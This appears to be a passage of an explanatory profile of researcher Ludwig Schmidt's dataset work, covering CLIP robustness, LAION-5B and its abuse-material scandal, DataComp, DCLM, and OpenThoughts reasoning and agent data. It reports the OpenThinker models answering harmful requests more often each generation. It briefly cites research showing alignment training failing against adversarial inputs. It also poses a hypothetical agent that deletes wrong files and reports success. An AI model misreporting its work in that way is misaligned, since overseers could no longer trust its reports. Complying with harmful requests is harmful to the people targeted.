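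In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues searched for test images in LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 400 million image-text pairs. They found near-copies of 3.1 percent of the images in one sketch test, compared with 0.04 percent in ImageNet's training set. They then took a version of LAION without duplicates and removed about 8 million of its 200 million images, including every image that resembled a test sketch more closely than anything in ImageNet did. A CLIP model retrained on the rest scored 44.8 percent on the sketches, down from 50.2, while the ImageNet trend predicted only about 14. Close resemblance to individual test images therefore explained little of CLIP's advantage.

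But deleting the sketches most like the test images left many others in place. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, counted about 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions in a training set pruned by the 2023 method. They built a classifier to separate renditions from photographs, assembled a training set of 57 million photographs, and compared it with mixed sets of the same size. They also cleaned the test sets, which contained both kinds of image.

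| Training set for CLIP | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs with 13 million renditions swapped in | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them. On unusual photographs, such as objects seen from odd angles, the model trained only on photographs was as robust as one trained on all of LAION. These results support the claim that data determines robustness, but they also make it less impressive, because much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle unfamiliar kinds of image came from training on those kinds. This suggests that adding pictures of snow to the training data would help the pedestrian detector trained in California.

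Training on diverse styles does help CLIP somewhat with styles it has not seen. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP on controlled mixtures of styles and tested it on sketches. Training mostly on photographs gave 19.5 percent accuracy. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1 percent, still well below the 44.3 percent reached with sketches of the tested classes. Adding sketches of only some classes slightly lowered accuracy on sketches of the other classes, possibly because the model learned that sketches show only the classes it had seen sketched.

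Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures, and CLIP was consistently more robust. This counts against the finding that language and the contrastive loss add almost nothing. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a result closer to the original in *Data or Language Supervision*, a study Schmidt co-advised. They trained CLIP and DINO, a method that uses no text, on the same 10 million images, and the two models scored 53.0 and 53.5 percent on ImageNetV2. Language helped on other tasks. CLIP led by about 21 points at telling car models apart, and by 7.5 points on questions about text in images when each network served as the vision encoder of a larger model. However, the robustness tests were replications of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which are much milder shifts than a change from photographs to sketches. The two studies can both be right, and whether language helps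 with the harder shifts is still open.

### Keeping robustness during fine-tuning

Developers usually adapt a model such as CLIP to their own task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialized dataset. This raises accuracy on the task but often makes the model less robust. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found that averaging the model's parameters before and after fine-tuning avoids most of this loss:

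θ = (1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ₁

Here θ₀ stands for the original parameters, θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, and α for a number between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, a parameter that fine-tuning moved from 0.2 to 0.6 ends up at 0.4. The result is a single network, so running it takes no more compute than running either of the two it came from.

| CLIP model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
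| Before fine-tuning | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| After fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of the two (α = 0.5) | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The averaged model beat both the original and the fine-tuned model on both measures. Averaging two networks trained separately from scratch usually gives results no better than guessing. It works here because fine-tuning starts from the original network and apparently stays in a region where weights between the two models also have low error. Wortsman and colleagues observed this in experiments but could not fully explain it. The two models also tend to make different mistakes, and the original is more confident on most of the distribution shifts.

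They also found that ordinary test scores are a poor guide for choosing fine-tuning settings. Two learning rates (how far each training step moves the parameters) gave ImageNet scores within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracy on shifted data differed by as much as 8 points. Averaging made this choice matter much less. The method also helped with satellite images and wildlife photographs, where the original CLIP scored below 30 percent. All the experiments were in image classification.

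The paper was a best paper finalist at CVPR in 2022. It lists Schmidt under both Washington and the Toyota Research Institute, and is one of the few published records of his time at Toyota. It also qualifies his case for data, because the robustness came from CLIP's training set but how much of it remained after fine-tuning depended on the algorithm.

### LAION-5B and OpenCLIP

If the training data matters most, researchers need to see it, but OpenAI had released CLIP without its dataset. LAION, a non-profit that the German high-school teacher Christoph Schuhmann founded in 2021, set out to build a public substitute. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. LAION volunteers ran part of the data collection on their own computers. The paper credits Schmidt and six others with equal senior contributions.

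The process had four main steps.

1. Search the web pages archived by Common Crawl, a public archive, for images with alt-text, the description that a browser can show or read aloud in place of a picture.
2. Detect the language of the text.
3. Download the images and discard pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, along with redundant or potentially malicious files.
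4. Score each remaining pair with an existing CLIP model and drop it if the image and text match poorly. The cut-off was a similarity of 0.28 for English and 0.26 for everything else.

The last step removed about 90 percent of some 50 billion pairs. Of the rest, 2.32 billion had English text, 2.26 billion had text in other languages, and 1.27 billion had text in no clearly identifiable language, often the name of a product or place. LAION published the links, the text and various scores, but not the image files. Filtering with CLIP made the project affordable, but the dataset inherited CLIP's errors and biases.

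To check the data, the team trained new models with OpenCLIP, an open-source version of OpenAI's training method that Schmidt had helped write. With 400 million LAION pairs, the smallest model scored 62.9 percent on ImageNet, compared with 63.3 percent for OpenAI's. The largest scored 72.8 percent, compared with 75.6, and trailed by 9 points on ObjectNet, a test of household objects in unusual settings. Training on the 2.3 billion English pairs nearly closed the ImageNet gap but left a 3.6-point gap on ObjectNet. The public data was therefore good enough to reproduce most of CLIP's performance.

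LAION-5B won an Outstanding Datasets and Benchmarks Paper Award at NeurIPS 2022. In a report on the award by the Allen School, Washington's computer science school, Schmidt called the dataset "a grassroots community effort" and said that "this kind of collaboration is essential to driving progress in machine learning". He said it offered "a unique opportunity to study the influence of the data" on how models behave, and hoped others would use it to develop better open datasets. In the same report, Wortsman, then a doctoral student, called open datasets a step towards safer and less biased models.

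### The abuse material in LAION-5B

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to child sexual abuse material. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) write in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that researchers found more than a thousand such images, and they blame LAION's "indiscriminate data collection practices". LAION took the dataset offline. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after checking the links against lists from child-protection organizations.

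The original team had tried to filter out illegal images automatically. Schuhmann and colleagues warned that harmful images would probably get through, and they advised using the dataset only for academic research. Stability AI still used a subset of LAION-5B to train early versions of Stable Diffusion, its widely used image generator.

Defenders of openness can point out that outsiders found the material because they could search the dataset. The images were already on the web, and a company that collected them just as carelessly for a private dataset might never have had to tell anyone. The paper similarly argued that closed datasets prevent the wider research community from finding the causes of a model's bad behaviour.

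Publication also did harm, because it circulated a searchable list of links before anyone had checked it adequately. Withdrawing the list could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. Openness helped both to expose the problem and to spread it, but the underlying failure was in the screening. The cleaned release suggests that better screening is compatible with publication, but it came more than two years after the first release.

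The episode may also have made other developers more secretive. Taylor and colleagues note that Stability AI named LAION as a source for its early models but described the data for a 2024 model only vaguely, and they suggest that scrutiny of LAION and of AI developers may be one reason. LAION also faced lawsuits over copyrighted images and criticism for hateful text in its captions. If disclosure mainly brings such trouble, companies have less reason to disclose, and outside researchers lose the access Schmidt argued for.

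### DataComp: a contest between datasets

LAION had shown that a public dataset could come close to a private one, but its designers had chosen many of the filtering rules without comparing the alternatives. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for comparing them. Schmidt was again the senior author, listed under Washington, LAION and the Allen Institute for AI.

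Unlike most machine-learning benchmarks, which fix the data and let researchers change the model, DataComp has them change the data while the model, the training code and the amount of computation stay fixed. Entrants either select examples from a common pool of up to 12.8 billion image-text pairs or bring their own. The organizers' code then trains a CLIP model on the chosen data and evaluates it on 38 tests. The model makes more passes through a smaller selection. At the largest scale, for example, it goes through 6.4 billion pairs twice or 3.2 billion pairs four times. The smallest of the four scales takes about four hours on one graphics processor, so a university group can take part. The ranking of data-filtering methods at one scale predicted their ranking at another fairly well.

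The best filter that Gadre and colleagues tried kept only pairs that ranked in the top 30 percent for image-text match, according to CLIP, and whose images resembled ImageNet's training images. This left 1.4 billion pairs. A model trained on them scored 79.2 percent on ImageNet, compared with 72.3 percent after training on the unfiltered pool and 75.5 percent for OpenAI's CLIP, all with the same architecture and amount of computation. Choosing subsets at random never helped, so the gain came from which examples the filter kept.

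The ImageNet gain overstates the overall improvement, because one of the two rules selected images for their resemblance to ImageNet. Across all 38 tests, the average rose from 62.1 to 66.3, a gain of 4.2 points compared with 6.9 on ImageNet. A filter modelled on LAION's did slightly better than the method on tests that match images with captions. Still, the higher average shows that careful selection can improve a model without changing the training algorithm. Schmidt and others later applied the same design to language models.

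Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) give some independent support in their survey *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. They tested whether misleading surroundings fool 194 public models. One test pastes city cars and country cars onto urban or rural backgrounds, next to objects such as traffic lights or cows, and records accuracy on the combination that a model handles worst. This accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the number of parameters (0.05) but moderately correlated with the number of training examples (0.41). Models trained on one filtered dataset of about 2 billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7 percent, against 54.1 percent for those trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. These averages come from different sets of models, so data may not explain the whole difference, but smaller comparisons that changed only the dataset pointed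 the same way.

### Doctoral students at Washington

Schmidt advised or co-advised several doctoral students whose research developed parts of this argument. He and Ali Farhadi co-advised Mitchell Wortsman, who worked on combining the parameters of trained models, co-authored LAION-5B and DataComp, and later joined Anthropic.

Thao Nguyen studied how to choose and mix training data. Her 2022 paper with Schmidt and others, *Quality Not Quantity*, found that combining two sources of images tends to give a model robustness between what each source gives alone. Adding data from a worse source can therefore make a model less robust.

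Joshua Gardner studied the same questions in tabular data, such as medical and financial records. With Schmidt and Zoran Popović, he built TableShift, a 2023 benchmark of 15 prediction tasks in which the test data come from a different population or setting than the training data. As with images, models that did better on data like their training data generally did better on shifted data too, and methods designed for robustness did not consistently beat ordinary ones.

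## Stanford and Anthropic: data for language models and agents, and his views on AI safety

By spring 2024, when Schmidt spoke at an ICLR workshop, he was a member of the technical staff at Anthropic, on leave from the University of Washington and due to join Stanford. Stanford Data Science welcomed him in May 2025 as its fourth core faculty member, jointly appointed with the computer science department, and said he planned to work on datasets for AI agents and for the sciences. A November 2025 Stanford University interview, *How Stanford researchers design reliable, human-focused AI systems*, lists him as technical staff at both Anthropic and LAION. His biography for a May 2026 talk, *Data for training and evaluating agents*, lists Stanford and Anthropic.

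Schmidt's Stanford profile lists courses for 2026–27, so he was still on the faculty in late 2026. It doesn't mention Anthropic, so the latest dated evidence of his job there is from May 2026. His biographies give his job title at Anthropic but not what he works on. The three projects described below list only his university affiliations, so they don't show what he does there either.

At Stanford he advises the doctoral students Audrey Xie and Dhruba Ghosh and co-advises Etash Guha and John Yang. Guha is a lead author on both OpenThoughts papers, which extend Schmidt's case for better and open training data from image models to language models.

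### DCLM: choosing web text

DataComp for Language Models, or DCLM, applies the rules of the original DataComp contest to text. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) supplied a pool of 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Common Crawl collected before 2023. Schmidt shared senior authorship with Vaishaal Shankar of Apple and Achal Dave of the Toyota Research Institute. Six other co-authors listed the Toyota institute as an affiliation: Samir Gadre, Sedrick Keh, Kushal Arora, Jean Mercat, Igor Vasiljevic and Thomas Kollar.

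Entrants can work at five scales. The smallest run takes about 26 hours on one high-end graphics processor and the largest about 7,300. Results from small runs predict those from larger ones fairly well. Across ten ways of choosing data, scores for a model of 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at the smallest scale and 0.98 with scores at the middle scale.

The full evaluation has 53 tasks. For the main comparisons, Li and colleagues used 22 that give steady results even for small models, and rescaled each score to remove the benefit of guessing:

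centred accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

CORE is the average score over the 22 tasks, with each score rescaled so that random guessing gets zero and a perfect score stays at 100 percent. On a four-choice test, for example, 64 percent correct becomes 52 percent. In 416 baseline experiments, using a small model to decide which pages to keep made the largest difference.

| How the filter chooses pages | CORE score, 1.4-billion-parameter model |
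|---|---|
| Simple rules only, such as removing spam | 27.5 |
| Pages that other pages are most likely to link to | 26.1 |
| A language model judges whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| A language model finds the text predictable | 29.0 |
| A word-pair classifier trained on good and random pages | 30.2 |

The winning classifier is very simple. Li and colleagues trained it to distinguish about 200,000 examples of good text from as many random web pages, using only the words and pairs of words they contain. They then scored every page with it and kept the top 10 percent. The choice of good examples mattered a lot. A 7-billion-parameter model had a CORE score of 41.0 when the examples were instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, compared with 35.7 when they were Wikipedia articles. Human judgements of quality were of little use for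 finding good training text.

Mixing in Wikipedia, books and other trusted sources raised the score of a weaker web dataset by 2.2 points but lowered the best one's score by 1.2.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the best dataset, with some code and mathematics added, scored 64 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The best earlier model with open data had scored 57 percent and used more computation. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66 percent but used 6.6 times the computation. To check whether leaked test questions explained the result, Li and colleagues removed the MMLU overlaps they could detect from the training data and repeated a smaller training run. The score rose from 51.8 to 52.7 percent, so those overlaps had not inflated it.

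A more serious objection is that the classifier favours explanatory answers to questions, and many of the tests consist of questions, so some of the gain may come from matching the style of the tests. DataComp's best image filter similarly favoured pictures that looked like ImageNet. The models were also weaker at code and mathematics, and the experiments stopped at 7 billion parameters. DCLM's scores come from an earlier generation of models, but later open datasets, including Nemotron-CC, built on its benchmark or methods.

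### OpenThoughts: teaching a model to reason

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. A cheap way to build one is to have a strong model (the teacher) solve many problems, then train a smaller model (the student) to imitate its written solutions. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) studied which problems and solutions to use for this training. Schmidt was again a senior author, with Alexandros Dimakis, and the paper appeared at ICLR in 2026.

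They worked through six steps of the procedure in more than 1,000 ablation experiments, each of which changed one step and held the rest fixed. In a typical experiment, they built a dataset of 31,600 examples, trained the same 7-billion-parameter student model on it and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science.

1. Collect questions. They tried 27 sources for code, 21 for mathematics and 14 for science. The best code source beat the worst by about 17 points on the overall average.
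2. Mix the sources. Questions from the two best code sources gave an average of 41.3, and questions from the best sixteen gave 36.4.
3. Filter the questions. Keeping the ones that a language model rated hardest worked best for code. For mathematics and science, it was better to keep the ones that drew the longest answers.
4. Sample several solutions. Asking the teacher to solve about 2,000 questions 16 times each did roughly as well as asking it to solve 31,600 questions once.
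5. Check the answers. No method of removing bad solutions gave a significant gain.
6. Choose the teacher. The model with the better benchmark scores was not the better teacher.

Surprisingly, checking the solutions used for training did not improve scores in mathematics. The team generated 63,200 solutions and compared ways of choosing half of them. A random half gave an average score of 41.6, and a half checked by a GPT model gave 40.0. Keeping everything gave 41.9, so the team dropped the checking step. One possible reason is that checking removes the hardest problems, which the teacher gets wrong most often but a student may still learn from. These are only benchmark scores, so they don't rule out that training on unchecked solutions makes students more confident when they are wrong.

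Students of QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, beat students of DeepSeek-R1 by 1.9 points when trained on code and by 2.6 when trained on mathematics. Guha and colleagues call QwQ the weaker model, but it averages 64.2 over all twelve benchmarks to DeepSeek's 65.3. It trails by 23 points on one set of engineering-entrance problems and leads on several other benchmarks. The experiment shows that a small lead in test scores is a poor reason to choose a teacher, but it is much weaker evidence that a clearly worse model could teach better.

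The final dataset has 1.2 million examples, 850,000 of them mathematical. The student model trained on it, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged 55.3 across the twelve benchmarks, compared with 42.9 for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on its own private data. Four of the twelve benchmarks were not used to choose the data, and the student did well on three of those, so the gain did not come only from tuning to the tests.

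### What the reasoning scores missed

Guha and colleagues also tested whether their models refuse dangerous requests, using 400 prompts on topics such as cybercrime and disinformation. Another language model rated the replies, and the researchers counted only those with the worst possible rating.

| Model | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model | 14.5% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 36.8% |
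| OpenThinker2-7B | 42.8% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 55.5% |

That is a rise from 58 harmful replies to 222. Over three rounds of improvement, each generation reasoned better on the chosen benchmarks but was less safe than the last, a loss those benchmarks could not detect. Guha and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between reasoning and safety, but the experiment can't show that the trade-off is unavoidable. They used no safety examples in training, and fine-tuning is known to weaken a model's earlier safety training even when the new data is harmless. They proposed adding safety data in future versions.

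In another test, they reworded simple logic problems without changing how to solve them. OpenThinker-32B, a larger model from the project, was right nearly every time on two versions of one problem and almost never on a third. Other models trained by imitation were inconsistent in the same way, including some that had also had reinforcement learning. OpenAI's closed models o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less. The imitation-trained models still did far better on average than ordinary language models, but someone who tried only the first two versions would have thought OpenThinker-32B had mastered the problem. Schmidt's replication of ImageNet had exposed the same kind of weakness in image classifiers.

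### OpenThoughts-Agent

An agent is a model that acts through a computer, issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next step, often for dozens of turns. A training example for an agent contains a task and the full record of a teacher model's attempt at it. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) applied the OpenThoughts method to such records. Schmidt and Benjamin Feuer were the senior authors.

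The team ran more than 100 ablation experiments, most of them with 10,000 attempts and an 8-billion-parameter student. They compared options on three benchmarks of programming and command-line work. Scores on one of these ranged from 0 to 32 percent and on another from 0.4 to 11, so a plain average would have let the first decide nearly everything. They therefore converted each score to a z-score:

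z = (score − mean of all options) / standard deviation of all options

They based the ranking on the average of the three z-scores. The source of the tasks made the biggest difference of everything they varied. They tried 95 ways of producing tasks, and the best ones were each strong in a narrow area. Artificial bugs in real software projects were best for teaching a model to repair code, and questions from a forum for computer users were best for command-line work. Combining the top four sources gave better all-round results than using the top one alone.

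The strongest model was again a poor teacher. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had the best benchmark scores of the five candidates, but its students averaged 11.9 percent, compared with 18.2 percent for students of GLM-4.7, an older and weaker model. This gap is much wider than the one between QwQ and DeepSeek, so it is better evidence that a model can be better at a task but worse at teaching it. Discarding attempts of fewer than five turns also helped, even when the team held the total amount of text constant.

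Scaling up to 100,000 examples was harder. Recording more attempts at the same tasks stopped helping after about 31,600 examples. Adding more sources did not reliably help either, and using sixteen lowered the scores. The successful method was to reword tasks from the smallest source, a forum about the Tezos blockchain, which turned 997 tasks into more than 21,000 versions. The same kind of rewording had brought no gain at 10,000 examples, so a small experiment would have been misleading.

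The team then trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on the result. The trained model averaged 44.8 percent across seven benchmarks, compared with 40.9 percent for Nemotron-Terminal-32B, the best earlier open-data model from the same or an older model family.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-32B before training | Nemotron-Terminal-32B | OpenThinkerAgent-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 29.1 | 41.9 | 54.0 |
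| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 7.5 | 25.1 | 26.2 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 28.9 | 24.9 | 32.4 |
| BFCL-Parity (calling software tools) | 68.3 | 69.1 | 85.9 |
| MedAgentBench (healthcare) | 6.8 | 62.6 | 47.8 |
| GAIA-127 (general assistance) | 9.7 | 22.3 | 23.6 |
| FinanceAgent-Terminal (finance) | 9.3 | 40.7 | 44.0 |
| Average | 22.8 | 40.9 | 44.8 |

Schmidt's 2026 biography lists Terminal-Bench among his own group's projects.

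The average depends heavily on which benchmarks it includes. Without the healthcare benchmark, the new model's lead would be 7.0 points instead of 3.9. A hospital choosing between the two models would care mostly about that benchmark, where the new model is almost 15 points behind. The scores are also somewhat inflated for every model, because Raoof and colleagues ran each one in two control programs and reported the better result for each benchmark.

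An average success rate also does not show how dependable an agent is. An agent that always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the rest scores 50 percent, as does one with an even chance of succeeding on every task. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but the second has only a one in eight chance of completing any given task three times in a row. The score also treats all failures alike, so an agent that stops and reports a problem gets the same zero as one that deletes the wrong files and reports success.

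In a smaller study, the team added reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when its code passes the tests. The choice of tasks mattered here too. Short programming exercises raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on the three main benchmarks from 15.1 to 21.7, while practice at translating English into shell commands left it at 14.1. It is unknown whether the same method works for larger models.

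### His views on data, and how far they concern safety

In the 2025 interview with Stanford University, Schmidt said that AI models still make mistakes that limit their usefulness for complex tasks, and that "some of these mistakes are due to deficiencies in the training data". He expected researchers to run out of internet text eventually. He also expected the field to move from chatbots to agents that complete complex tasks on their own, which "will likely require new specialized training data".

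His group's experiments support all three points to some degree. DCLM held the model and training method fixed, so the differences in its scores came from the data. Its filters kept only 3.8 trillion of 240 trillion tokens of text. The remaining text was about a quarter of what Meta used to train Llama 3 8B, though a stricter filter makes the shortage look worse. OpenThoughts partly addresses the shortage by having models write new examples.

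The case for specialized data is the strongest. Guha and colleagues searched a large collection of web text for long worked reasoning and found little that resembled the output of reasoning models. They also trained a small model to classify US Supreme Court opinions as liberal or conservative, using 2,000 cases that DeepSeek-R1 had labelled five times each. The small model's accuracy rose from 27 to 82 percent, compared with 74 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

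These are mainly views about usefulness. Schmidt told Stanford that he wants models to become "more reliable collaborators". The reporter, not Schmidt, said that good datasets teach systems to perform "reliably and safely". Reliability is part of safety when a mistake can hurt someone, as with an agent that handles medical records. But a model can also reliably help a criminal, and OpenThinker3 became better at reasoning and more likely to answer harmful requests. Better data in Schmidt's sense therefore doesn't automatically make a model safer; someone has to make safety a goal of the data and then measure it.

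He has worked on safety more directly with others. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2023), with Schmidt as one of eleven authors, found that training models to be helpful and harmless did not reliably hold up against inputs designed to defeat it. The introduction notes that "some alignment researchers" see advanced language models as a possible existential risk, and says that if they are right, even a single successful attack could be devastating. The eleven authors do not say whether they agree. The OpenThoughts-Agent paper, also co-written, warns that people could misuse agents to take unauthorized actions on shared systems, and recommends isolating agents from other systems and keeping them under human oversight.

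Schmidt's interview, talk abstracts and biographies contain no statement by him on catastrophic risk, AI regulation or a pause in development. His job at Anthropic is not evidence of what he thinks about these issues.

### Open data and a closed company

Schmidt's university projects publish their data, code and models, while Anthropic keeps the parameters and training data of its Claude models private. In the abstract for his May 2026 talk, Schmidt named Anthropic's Claude Code as an example of the new agents and presented his own projects as a way "to build and understand agentic models in the open". He does not comment on working for both Stanford and Anthropic in either the abstract or the Stanford interview.

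LAION, his other affiliation in the interview, urged the European Parliament in a 2023 open letter to support open-source research, on the grounds that transparency promotes safety. In a second letter that year, *Towards a Transparent AI Future*, LAION compared open AI to the Linux operating system and argued that public scrutiny lets people find and fix weaknesses quickly. Holding a post at LAION or Anthropic doesn't mean that Schmidt shares the organization's views.

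The comparison with Linux also has a weak point. Linux users want security fixes and will install them, but someone who uses an open model to get harmful answers has no reason to switch to a safer version. The small size of the OpenThinker models limits the danger, but the same loss of safety would be harder to excuse in a stronger open model.

Anyone can examine the OpenThoughts data for the cause of the rise in harmful answers and test a remedy, the benefit the LAION-5B paper had claimed for open datasets. This is harder when developers keep their data secret. Raoof and colleagues point out that the paper for DeepSeek-V4, a model whose parameters are public, has more than 50 pages on its design and training but only two paragraphs on its data.
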